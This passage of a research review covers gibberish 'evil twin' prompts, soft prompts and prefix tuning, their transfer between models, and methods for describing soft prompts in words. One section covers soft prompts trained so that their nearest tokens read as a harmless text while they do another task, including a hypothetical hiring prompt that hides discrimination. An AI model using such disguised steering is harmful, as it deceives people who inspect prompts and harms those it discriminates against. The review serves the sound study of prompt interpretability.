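
In a second test, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token and measured how much the output changed. Replacing a token usually changed the effect of a twin more than the effect of an original prompt, especially on Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2. Very few tokens in those twins were irrelevant, though the researchers had expected a few relevant words to produce the effect and the rest to be padding.

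This result has more than one explanation. The odd-looking tokens may contribute to the prompt's effect. Ordinary sentences are also redundant enough that a reader or a model can often fill in a missing word, while a string fitted token by token lacks this redundancy. The placeholder is itself an unusual token and could disturb a fragile string. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which describes a similar test with other replacements, reports that such prompts do contain several filler tokens.

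Two attempts to make the twins look more like ordinary text had different effects. Twins found with the penalty for unlikely text beat those found without it in only 30% of cases, though they still beat GPT-4's guesses in 81%. The second attempt limited the search to tokens found in a body of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting twins had fewer special characters and did about as well as those from the unrestricted search, beating them in 56% of comparisons. The Cyrillic letters and stray symbols are therefore not essential, even if some of them help in a particular string. Both comparisons are rough, because each version of the search could start from a different one of GPT-4's five guesses.

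### Do twins work on other models?

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 Vicuna twins, unchanged, to 14 models. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. A score of 3 meant that it did so faithfully, 2 that it had the general idea, and 1 that it did not answer the prompt at all. Some of the results were:

| Model | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used for the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
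| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the twins got the top score. Success on Llama 2 is not very informative, because Vicuna-7B is a tuned version of that model. Gemini Pro is a separate model from Google, and slightly more twins got the top score on it than on Vicuna. Transfer to an unrelated model counts against the control view, as it did with the prompts of Deng and colleagues. It fits the other two views, since a model could use the words in a twin either as content or as evidence.

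However, the study does not report baseline ratings from GPT-4 for replies to the original prompts, to its own guesses or to a few keywords such as "aerate soil two ways". We therefore can't tell how much of the 75 is due to the search. The scale may also penalize cautious models, since a request to clarify the garbled text would score 1.

A second transfer experiment used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, which all learned from the same data in the same order. Melamed and colleagues searched for twins of 100 ordinary sentences on each model and measured their divergence on all the others. They concluded that twins transfer well from large models to small ones and poorly in the other direction. These are the average divergences for the two extremes:

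| | Tested on the 70-million model | Tested on the 6.9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the 70-million model | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| Found on the 6.9-billion model | 18.0 | 19.7 |

Twins transferred somewhat better from the large model to the small one than the other way. On the large model, twins found on the small model had a divergence of 28.5, about 44% higher than the 19.7 for twins found on the large model itself. On the small model, twins found on the large model had a divergence of 18.0, about 35% higher than the 13.3 for twins found on the small one. Comparing a twin's divergence before and after the move would exaggerate the difference, because divergences tend to be lower on the small model whatever the prompt. Deng and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their classification prompts, which transferred better from small models to large ones, so there may be no general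 rule.

The Pythia twins were also much further from their originals than most of the Vicuna examples were. The Pythia searches started from arbitrary tokens. A base model can continue an ordinary sentence in many ways, which probably makes its range of continuations harder to match.

### Has the result held up on later models?

The models in the original study date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In the closest replication, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) repeated the search on 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, using 1,200 prompts for each. They kept the twins with a divergence of 10 or less. The share kept ranged from 44% on a base version of Qwen2.5 to 96% on a base version of Gemma 2.

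In all three families with base models of several sizes, the largest base model had the fewest successes. For Llama 3.2, for example, the search succeeded for 891 prompts on the 1-billion-parameter model and 638 on the 3-billion-parameter model. Close twins may be rarer in larger models, or the search may need more than the 500 steps it had. A divergence of 10 is also a generous limit for a twin, more than twice the divergence of the star formation string.

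Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested larger models with a different kind of string. For each of a set of short texts, they searched for the garbled version that a model would be most likely to turn back into the original when asked to translate it into ordinary language. The search used two older models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Five other models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then answered plain English questions about the garbled texts. One set of texts described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other contained simple arithmetic problems.

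This experiment has the kind of baseline that the ratings of the twins lack. Each search began with the words of the text in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them, and Duan and colleagues tested those starting strings as well. The average accuracy of the five models was:

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
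| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

Models could answer about half of the questions on invented facts from shuffled words alone. The search added 26 points on those questions and 27 on arithmetic, and this benefit carried over to models it had never used. Answering these questions requires particular names and numbers from the text, so the garbled versions must preserve some specific content, more than a general hint about the kind of text. Readable text still worked best, by a wide margin on arithmetic. The newest of these models are from 2024, so these results don't show how the strongest current models would respond to such strings.

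### Why a twin cannot beat its original

The search for twins can show that a nonsensical string comes close to a readable prompt, but it cannot show that gibberish is better than plain language. The target of each search is the set of answers that a readable prompt produces, and that prompt's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value.

Gibberish can outperform a readable prompt when the target is one fixed text, as it did in the test by Nando Tezoh and colleagues. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) similarly report in *Talking Nonsense* that gibberish prompts for a chosen text often reached a lower loss than natural prompts. The star formation string, by contrast, has to match the whole distribution of answers to an ordinary request.

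The twins show that readability is unnecessary for much of a prompt's effect. But different processes inside a network can produce similar outputs, so a model that responds the same way to gibberish and to a sentence may still have needed to understand the sentence. In their follow-up, Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token of each prompt. Even with only a few of the numbers in each activation vector, the classifiers could tell twins from natural prompts with high accuracy, although the outputs were similar. They did little better than chance at telling one group of natural prompts from another. A model may therefore use a sentence's grammar and meaning when they are available, yet be able to reach a similar answer from scattered words.

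## How do soft prompts steer a model without using words?

A soft prompt is made of vectors that enter the network where token embeddings normally do, but training can give these vectors any values. A gibberish string, by contrast, still consists of tokens, and most of the close twins kept some readable words.

### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the simplest method. It needs a frozen model and a set of training examples, each with an input x and a desired output y:

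1. Create k vectors of the same length as the model's token embeddings. Fill them with random numbers or copy the embeddings of real tokens.
2. Look up the embeddings of the input's tokens, and put the k vectors in front of them.
3. Run the model on the whole sequence and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of y.
4. Follow the gradient back through the frozen network to the k vectors, and change them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
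5. Repeat with other examples, then store the k vectors for use with new inputs.

If P stands for the k vectors together, training looks for the P that maximizes this sum over the training examples:

Σ log p(y | P, x)

In the earlier example of a search for hard prompts, the current embedding was (1, 0) and the gradient was (−2, 1). Instead of jumping to another token, prompt tuning can subtract a small multiple of the gradient. With a multiple of 0.1, the new vector is:

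(1, 0) − 0.1 × (−2, 1) = (1.2, −0.1)

The predicted change in loss is 0.2 × (−2) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.5. Probably no token has exactly this embedding, but the network can process it like any other vector. The step is also small, so the prediction should be more reliable than for a jump between tokens.

### Prefix tuning

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained vectors at every layer of the network. In each layer of a transformer, every position has a key vector and a value vector. A later position compares its own query vector with the keys and averages the values, giving most weight to the positions whose keys match best. In prompt tuning, the frozen network computes the soft prompt's keys and values from trained input vectors. Prefix tuning instead trains the keys and values of a few extra positions directly.

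In a model that processes text from left to right, prefix tuning can do anything that prompt tuning can, because the prefix can contain the same keys and values that a soft prompt would produce. It can also contain combinations that no input vectors would produce. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller set of numbers together with a large extra network that turned them into the prefix. After training, they needed to keep only the prefix.

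Leaving that extra network aside, both methods train very few numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers, and embeddings, keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, the counts are:

| Method | Trained numbers | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 | 0.0012% |
| Prefix tuning, 20 positions | 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 | 0.075% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,000,000,000 | 100% |

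Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, and it was the standard against which both methods had to compete.

### What the first experiments found

Li and Liang mainly tested prefix tuning on turning tables into sentences. The model had to turn an entry such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into something like "Starbucks serves coffee." On a set of restaurant descriptions, a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights reached a BLEU score (overlap with reference texts) of 69.7 with a prefix and 68.2 with full fine-tuning. The finished prefix had only about 250,000 numbers. Prefix tuning had a larger advantage when examples were scarce, leading by 2.9 points on average with 50 to 500 of them. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarizing news articles.

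Training vectors only at the input, as prompt tuning does, worked much less well here, with a best score of 62.2 using ten vectors. Lester and colleagues found that this weakness depends on model size. They tested T5, a family of Google models with 77 million to 11 billion weights, on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion weights.

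Prompt-tuned T5-Large, with under 800 million weights, also beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion and used written prompts with a few worked examples. The comparison was unequal because the soft prompts were trained on full training sets of 250 to about 100,000 examples, far more than would fit into most written prompts.

The largest T5 was also the least sensitive to how researchers set up the training. Most model sizes needed more than one vector to do well and gained little beyond 20, but the largest did well with a single vector. On smaller models, starting the vectors from the embeddings of the possible answers worked best and starting from random numbers worked worst, but the difference disappeared at the largest size.

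Li and Liang had found a similar benefit from real words when training data were scarce. A prefix that started from the activations for "summarization" or "table-to-text" did slightly better than one that started from "elephant" or "divide", but even the irrelevant words did better than random numbers. The advantage of real words therefore cannot come only from their relevance to the task. They may also help by starting the search in a region where the network works normally.

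Freezing a model's weights may also improve its performance on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, prompt-tuned T5 scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. But on five other sets of questions, their scores were within two points of each other.

### How do soft prompts compare with other methods now?

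Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has since become the usual lower-resource alternative to full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights but adds a trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, the correction takes 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. This is more than the whole 20-vector soft prompt, and LoRA usually corrects many matrices.

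Recent comparisons disagree about how far soft prompts lag behind. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and code. *LoRA-PAR* (2025) includes a smaller test of Llama 2 7B on school arithmetic problems. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, to find objects in 20 kinds of specialized image, with ten training images per kind.

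| Test | Untrained model | Prompt tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 language datasets | about 57 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Arithmetic problems | 13.3 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
| Finding objects in images | 11.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

In the first test, every input already included a written instruction, and adding a trained soft prompt made the model worse on average. This looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what vectors can do. On recognizing duplicate questions, the untrained model scored 0.5 and the prompt-tuned one 0.7, while P-tuning, which also trains input vectors but generates them with a small network, scored 78.2. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for nearly everything, and it was a hundred times smaller than in the image experiment. They acknowledge that they did little tuning and conclude that soft prompts are harder to train.

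In the image experiment, the untrained model scored 11.3 with written instructions, and the best automatic search for a text prompt raised this to 12.5. One to three trained vectors reached 14.2, equal to the best of six versions of LoRA. These are single runs, and scores varied by 20–28% when training started from a different random state, so small differences mean little. LoRA reached 14.8 when it also had the written instructions.

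Soft prompts could lower scores here too, and on one dataset a soft prompt of eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. On medical images, neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored above 1, while a specialized detector trained on the same ten images per domain scored 35.3. Soft prompts seem to work mainly by drawing on abilities a model already has. Reynolds and McDonell made a similar argument about worked examples, which they said locate a task the model has already learned.

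Prefix tuning has fallen further out of use. In the test by Belanec and colleagues it averaged 45.9, although it came within two points of LoRA on the arithmetic problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trace the problem to the way attention divides its weight. If α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then at a single layer:

output = (1 − α) × output without the prefix + α × average of the prefix's values

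Attention takes a weighted average over the prefix and the input, so a long prefix reduces the input's share and a long input reduces the prefix's. The latter is a growing problem as models produce long chains of reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues moved the trained part outside this average and scored 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefix tuning in tests with few examples. But their version replaces the prefix with a trained matrix, so it is closer to a new part of the network than to a prompt.

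*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives another reason to prefer LoRA. Soft prompts and prefixes do not directly change the feed-forward layers. These parts of a transformer process each position separately, and many researchers think they store factual knowledge.

### Can a soft prompt move to another task or model?

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained soft prompts for 17 tasks of six types. On the same model, a prompt trained on one set of reviews usually worked well on another, but prompts moved to a different type of task usually did no better than random vectors.

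Moving to another model is harder because each model has its own embedding space. Vectors may differ in length, and even when they match, the same numbers can stand for different things. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small network to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa-large into soft prompts for the largest T5. They first trained it to bring the converted vectors close to those that T5 would have learned itself, but this worked only for the task used in training. Training the converter on T5's actual performance worked better. These are the accuracies after training it on laptop reviews:

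| Task on T5 | Random vectors | Converted prompt | Prompt trained on T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49.0% | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 31.8% | 32.4% | 90.5% |

The converted prompts worked for other reviews but not for a different type of task. Even the success with reviews is hard to interpret, because the converter could have learned to produce a general prompt for judging reviews, whatever vectors it received. The comparison with random vectors does not rule this out, because those vectors went straight into T5, not through the converter.

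Su and colleagues also measured which neurons each prompt activated. On RoBERTa, overlap in the neurons two prompts activated predicted transfer between tasks slightly better than the similarity of the prompts' vectors did (rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). They concluded that a prompt's effect inside the network matters more than where its vectors lie. That fits the control view, but the difference between the correlations is small.

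Later methods still adapt the vectors to the new model. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) uses a learned linear map. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, train the prompt on a small model made to imitate the large one. They then adjust it on the large model, using public text, until it changes that model's predictions much as it changed the small model's. These methods transfer mostly the prompt's effect, since the vectors change.

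In the image experiment, copying the vectors unconverted from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B raised the average score from 9.9 to 10.7, about 17% of the way to the 14.7 that the prompts achieved on their original model. The copied prompts helped on 13 kinds of image and hurt on seven.

Many gibberish strings transferred much better than this, even between unrelated models. But a hard prompt is transferred as text, and the new model looks up its own embedding for each token. Even RoBERTa's embedding for "film" would not work as that word if someone copied the raw numbers into T5. The difference in transfer therefore doesn't establish the control view's prediction that soft prompts exploit quirks of one network. A fairer test would be to learn a conversion between the models' embeddings from ordinary words alone, then check whether soft prompts still work after being converted.

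### What do soft prompts add to the case from gibberish?

A soft prompt contains no words, so an ordinary reading of it can't explain its effect, whereas a defender of the message view could still point to the readable words left in the twins. The input after the soft prompt is text, but Lester and colleagues left the task's name out of it, so T5 had to get much of the information about what to do from the vectors.

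The vectors might still encode a task that words could describe. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to put soft prompts into words, and the descriptions kept 32% of the original performance on average. So a weaker form of the message view remains possible, in which the model uses content that need not be in words.

Soft prompts also require a looser version of the evidence view. The account by Xie and colleagues relies on how probable a prompt is in each kind of text, but a vector that matches no token never occurs in text, so it has no such probability. The vector could still work as evidence if the network processed it like a blend of the words with nearby embeddings.

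One experiment with T5 gives this idea some support. The original T5 was trained to fill marked gaps in text, not to continue ordinary prose. Prompt tuning worked well on only two of its five sizes, and some of the others never learned to produce a valid answer. After the models were trained further to continue ordinary text, prompt tuning worked reliably on all five. Soft prompts seem to work better when a model already predicts natural text from what comes before it, although the largest T5 did well even without the extra training.

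Vectors can also steer a network that has no words to blend. The image experiment included a test with π0.5, a robot-control model that uses a separate module with no vocabulary to produce movements. The robot succeeded in moving an object from a counter to a cabinet in 5% of attempts without trained vectors, and in 1.7% with them at the language input alone. Adding vectors at the movement module's input as well raised its success rate to 23.3%. The same method lowered its success rate at opening a drawer from 30% to 21.7%.

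## Can a soft prompt be put into words?

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each trained vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it. Lester and colleagues tried this with their T5 prompts and found that the five tokens nearest to a vector tended to be closely related in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors were not related in this way.

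Some of the nearest tokens also fitted the task. For a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature or science, words like "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often. The names of the possible answers appeared too, even when training started from random numbers or common words. When training started from the names themselves, their appearance may only mean that the vectors had not moved far. But the tokens made little sense when read in order.

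### A prompt for one task that reads like another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading these readings can be. They trained soft prompts to do one task while keeping the vectors close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. Training minimized this sum:

total loss = task loss + γ × average squared distance from the embeddings of the chosen text

When γ is zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A large γ keeps the vectors close to the chosen text but makes the prompt worse at its task. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used a γ of 0.01.

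They used a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. Each search started from the embeddings of the chosen text. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the distance term. These are the averages:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, tied to an unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
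|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt, although its nearest tokens formed a line of code. The method worked poorly only with very short texts, and the overlap fell below 60% with four tokens.

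Khashabi and colleagues explain this in two steps. All the vectors in the region around a token have that token as their nearest, so infinitely many soft prompts are read as the same text. A deep network can also turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so one region can contain good prompts for many tasks. Consistent with this explanation, the loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest.

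The earlier training step illustrates the first point. It moved a vector from (1, 0) to (1.2, −0.1). The nearest token is still the one at (1, 0), so the reading stays the same even though the step should have improved the prompt.

Another test constrained the vectors to stay near correct descriptions of each task. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for unrelated texts, so good soft prompts are no easier to find near a correct description than near an unrelated text. Khashabi and colleagues take this as further evidence that soft prompts do not relate to the task they solve. That conclusion is too strong, because information about the task could still lie in the small shifts away from the words, which a nearest-token reading ignores.

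A few of their examples suggest it does. When a vector did drift to another word, the new word sometimes fitted the task. In a prompt for rating films, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five ratings. In a prompt for sorting news, the word "Category" appeared.

These soft prompts are also unusual, because Khashabi and colleagues trained them to have misleading readings. The prompts show that a reading needs some independent check, but not that readings of ordinary soft prompts are usually wrong. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt could make the model discriminate against a minority while its nearest tokens formed a harmless description.

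Nearest tokens can also be uninformative when no one is trying to deceive. In the image experiment described earlier, from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, training started from the embedding of a space character, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point. When the request didn't name the object, the trained vectors moved close to the model's vectors for pieces of images showing that object. A search through the vocabulary would have missed this task-related content.

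### Can training make a prompt readable?

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, require a readable prompt to be faithful (the text captures what the vectors do) and scrutable (a person can understand the text). They propose three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and the nearest embeddings, the difference in the model's output when the text replaces the vectors, and the difference in performance. A prompt of the kind Khashabi and colleagues trained can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

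A hard prompt is faithful by definition, because its text is exactly what the model receives. Patel and colleagues therefore looked for methods that produce prompts made of real tokens, and used low perplexity as a proxy for scrutability. The first method keeps a trained vector but computes each gradient at the nearest real embedding. On yes/no questions with a small T5, it scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, so it may be that neither prompt taught the model anything.

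They then added a penalty for high perplexity to RLPrompt, the reinforcement-learning search of Deng and colleagues, and looked for prompts to classify film reviews with a small version of GPT-2:

| Goal of the search | Accuracy | Five-token prompt found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy with a small perplexity penalty | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
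| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The results of Patel and colleagues show a trade-off between predictability and performance, which they interpret as a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. But the more predictable prompts, those with lower perplexity, were hardly easier to understand. One 15-token prompt consisted only of the words "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity without adding meaning. Part of the loss in performance may also come from the search, which can miss good readable prompts, as it did in the rewriting task of Deng and colleagues.

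### Reading the model's activations

Another approach leaves the soft prompt as it is and uses the model to describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. Give the same model a text that lists descriptions of several other classification tasks, followed by as many placeholder tokens as the soft prompt has vectors.
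3. At a chosen layer, replace the activations of the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text, and treat the continuation as a description of the soft prompt.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on two Llama models, with 12 soft prompts for each task. For film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They checked the descriptions by counting how many of the task's labels appeared and by measuring word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and longer soft prompts produced better descriptions.

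The labels are the more important check because the sample descriptions in step 2 already lead the model to produce what sounds like a classification task. A fluent description therefore proves little if its details are wrong.

The method has performed poorly in later tests. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most choices of the two layers produced nonsense. They tried all 1,024 combinations on sample tasks, then used the best one on new classification tasks with five labels each. InSPEcT recovered none of the labels. For a soft prompt that classified sentences about musical instruments, it described the task as deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text.

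Their own method did much better on these tasks. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on thousands of soft prompts paired with known labels, and it named 80% of the labels of new tasks. A second version, which wrote full instructions, worked for six of seven further datasets. On the seventh, film reviews with five ratings, it described sorting messages into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. This description was as fluent as the correct ones, so a reader who did not know the task could not have spotted the mistake.

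### Asking a model what a new word means

Researchers can also place a trained vector inside a sentence and ask about it in plain English. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to the vocabulary of a small Gemma model from Google and trained only its embedding. Each training example was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer," with the new token in the blank. The responses shared one trait, such as being very short, flattering or wrong. The trained embedding is in effect a one-vector soft prompt within an ordinary sentence.

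They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, or put 12 open questions about it and had a larger model summarize the replies as an instruction. To check these descriptions, they replaced the new word with the synonym or instruction and measured how much of the trait returned. They call this plug-in evaluation. A score of 0% means that the model behaved as usual, and 100% means that it showed the trait as strongly as the training examples did:

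| Trait | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions averaged 83%, compared with 92% for the new words. In one reply, the model described the word for wrong answers as producing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", though its training had included no description of the trait.

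However, the model had the new word in its context while it answered the questions, so its replies could display the trait as well as describe it. The larger model may then have inferred the trait from the style of those replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because the replies used that word more often.

The synonyms are harder to interpret. In an early experiment, the model listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

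"Lack" may be less strange than it seems, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. Asking for a "record" answer closed none of the gap, so not all odd requests have this effect, but asking for a "text" answer closed 60% of it. Without a test of randomly chosen nouns, it is hard to know how unusual "lack" is.

Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the word that training started from. The vector for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the vector for "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These words had almost no effect when used as text. The vector for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Asking for a precise answer shortens the response, but that may be a lucky result of the choice of starting word.

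This explanation does not cover every case. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used a Mistral model and started both new words from "general". The synonyms for the word that produced short answers were "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". Those for the word that produced child-friendly answers included "childlike" and "simple". None of these is close to "general", so training must have added the relevant content.

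Their model also made up words, including "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they had not prevented their model from writing it.

### Recovering a prompt that existed as text

A soft prompt trained on examples has no known description in words to compare with the model's account of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with a written prompt. The researchers told a Qwen model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue thousands of number sequences. Its continuations did not mention animals but still contained faint statistical traces of the instruction.

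They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the sequences. This soft prompt replaced the system prompt, the text at the start of a conversation that sets how a model should behave. Finally, they asked the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gave a generic answer, so they generated the text one sentence at a time, tried each candidate as a real system prompt and kept those with which the model best predicted the numbers.

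In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. With these texts as system prompts, the model named that animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompt and 5% for Qwen's default prompt. Searches for hard prompts on the same data never found a text that named the animal. Some, including greedy coordinate gradient, found strings that predicted the numbers better than the default prompt, but these strings hardly changed the model's stated preference.

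This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can put a soft prompt into words, but the case was favorable. A short English prompt had produced the data, so a short English description was bound to fit well. When Hu and colleagues instead created the preference by editing the model's activations, the search recovered it much less reliably. In about a third of those runs, the search evaluated a text that named the animal but selected another that predicted the numbers better.

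The recovered texts can also contain invented details. One revealed a tendency to flatter users, as intended, but also included a warning about being judgmental about carbs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand well how models put soft prompts into words. If a soft prompt makes a model write fondly about cats, the model may do so when asked for its instructions, much as it would when asked about pets, without reading the vectors as text.

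### Is the described content what produces the effect?

When a model describes a soft prompt in words, the description can work well mainly because of the method used to produce it. In the image experiment, researchers had the model describe the target objects with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5, compared with 11.3 for the original written instructions. But the same procedure without the soft prompt produced a written prompt that scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added only 0.3 points on average. It helped on ten kinds of image and hurt on the other ten.

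Even an accurate description may leave out most of what a soft prompt does. The descriptions by Kongsomjit and colleagues kept about a third of the soft prompts' performance, but correct human instructions did little better. On the training tasks, the human instructions scored about 0.24 on a measure of overlap with the right answers, while soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average. Format probably explains some of the difference. For instance, if every answer in the training examples is a single word, the soft prompt can lead the model to answer in one word, whereas the measure penalizes a correct answer in a long sentence.

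A description can also be right when the soft prompt works badly. One soft prompt was meant to make a model sort sentences under "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow". Kongsomjit and colleagues recovered all five labels from the soft prompt, so it contained that information, but the model was only 41% accurate when using it. They suggest that the vectors may contain a suitable instruction that the model is too weak to carry out.

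A soft prompt can contain information even when an attempt to describe it fails. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activations contain from what such a model can put into words. The same distinction applies to soft prompts. InSPEcT found none of the labels in the five-label tasks, yet a trained translator could recover most of them from the same kind of vectors.

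Ramati and colleagues came closer to linking a soft prompt's content with its effect. They trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words are misleading clues to the answer, the same weakness that made "nobody" an effective trigger. They asked the model which features it used for each label. When its reply contained one of the misleading words, the model also tended to predict the associated label too often, a bias that was absent on average when the reply didn't contain the word. This is still a correlation, and longer training could have increased both the bias and the number of such words in the replies.

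Plug-in evaluation shows that a description can cause the behavior when used as a prompt, but the trained vector could still produce the same behavior in a different way. Ramati and colleagues propose testing this more directly by editing the description, turning it back into vectors and checking whether the model's performance changes to match. If swapping "positive" and "negative" in the description of a film-review prompt gave vectors that made the model swap its answers, that would be much stronger evidence that the described content produces the effect.

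## Do irrelevant, misleading or meaningless prompts work as well as apt ones?

Researchers can test directly whether the content of a written prompt matters by replacing its request with a request for a different task, or with text unrelated to any task, and comparing the results. If the model does just as well, that is evidence against the message view, unless something else in the prompt shows the model what to do.

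### Misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each template combined the two sentences with some text, and the model answered "yes" or "no":

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
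|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Mildly misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Very misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | No added text |

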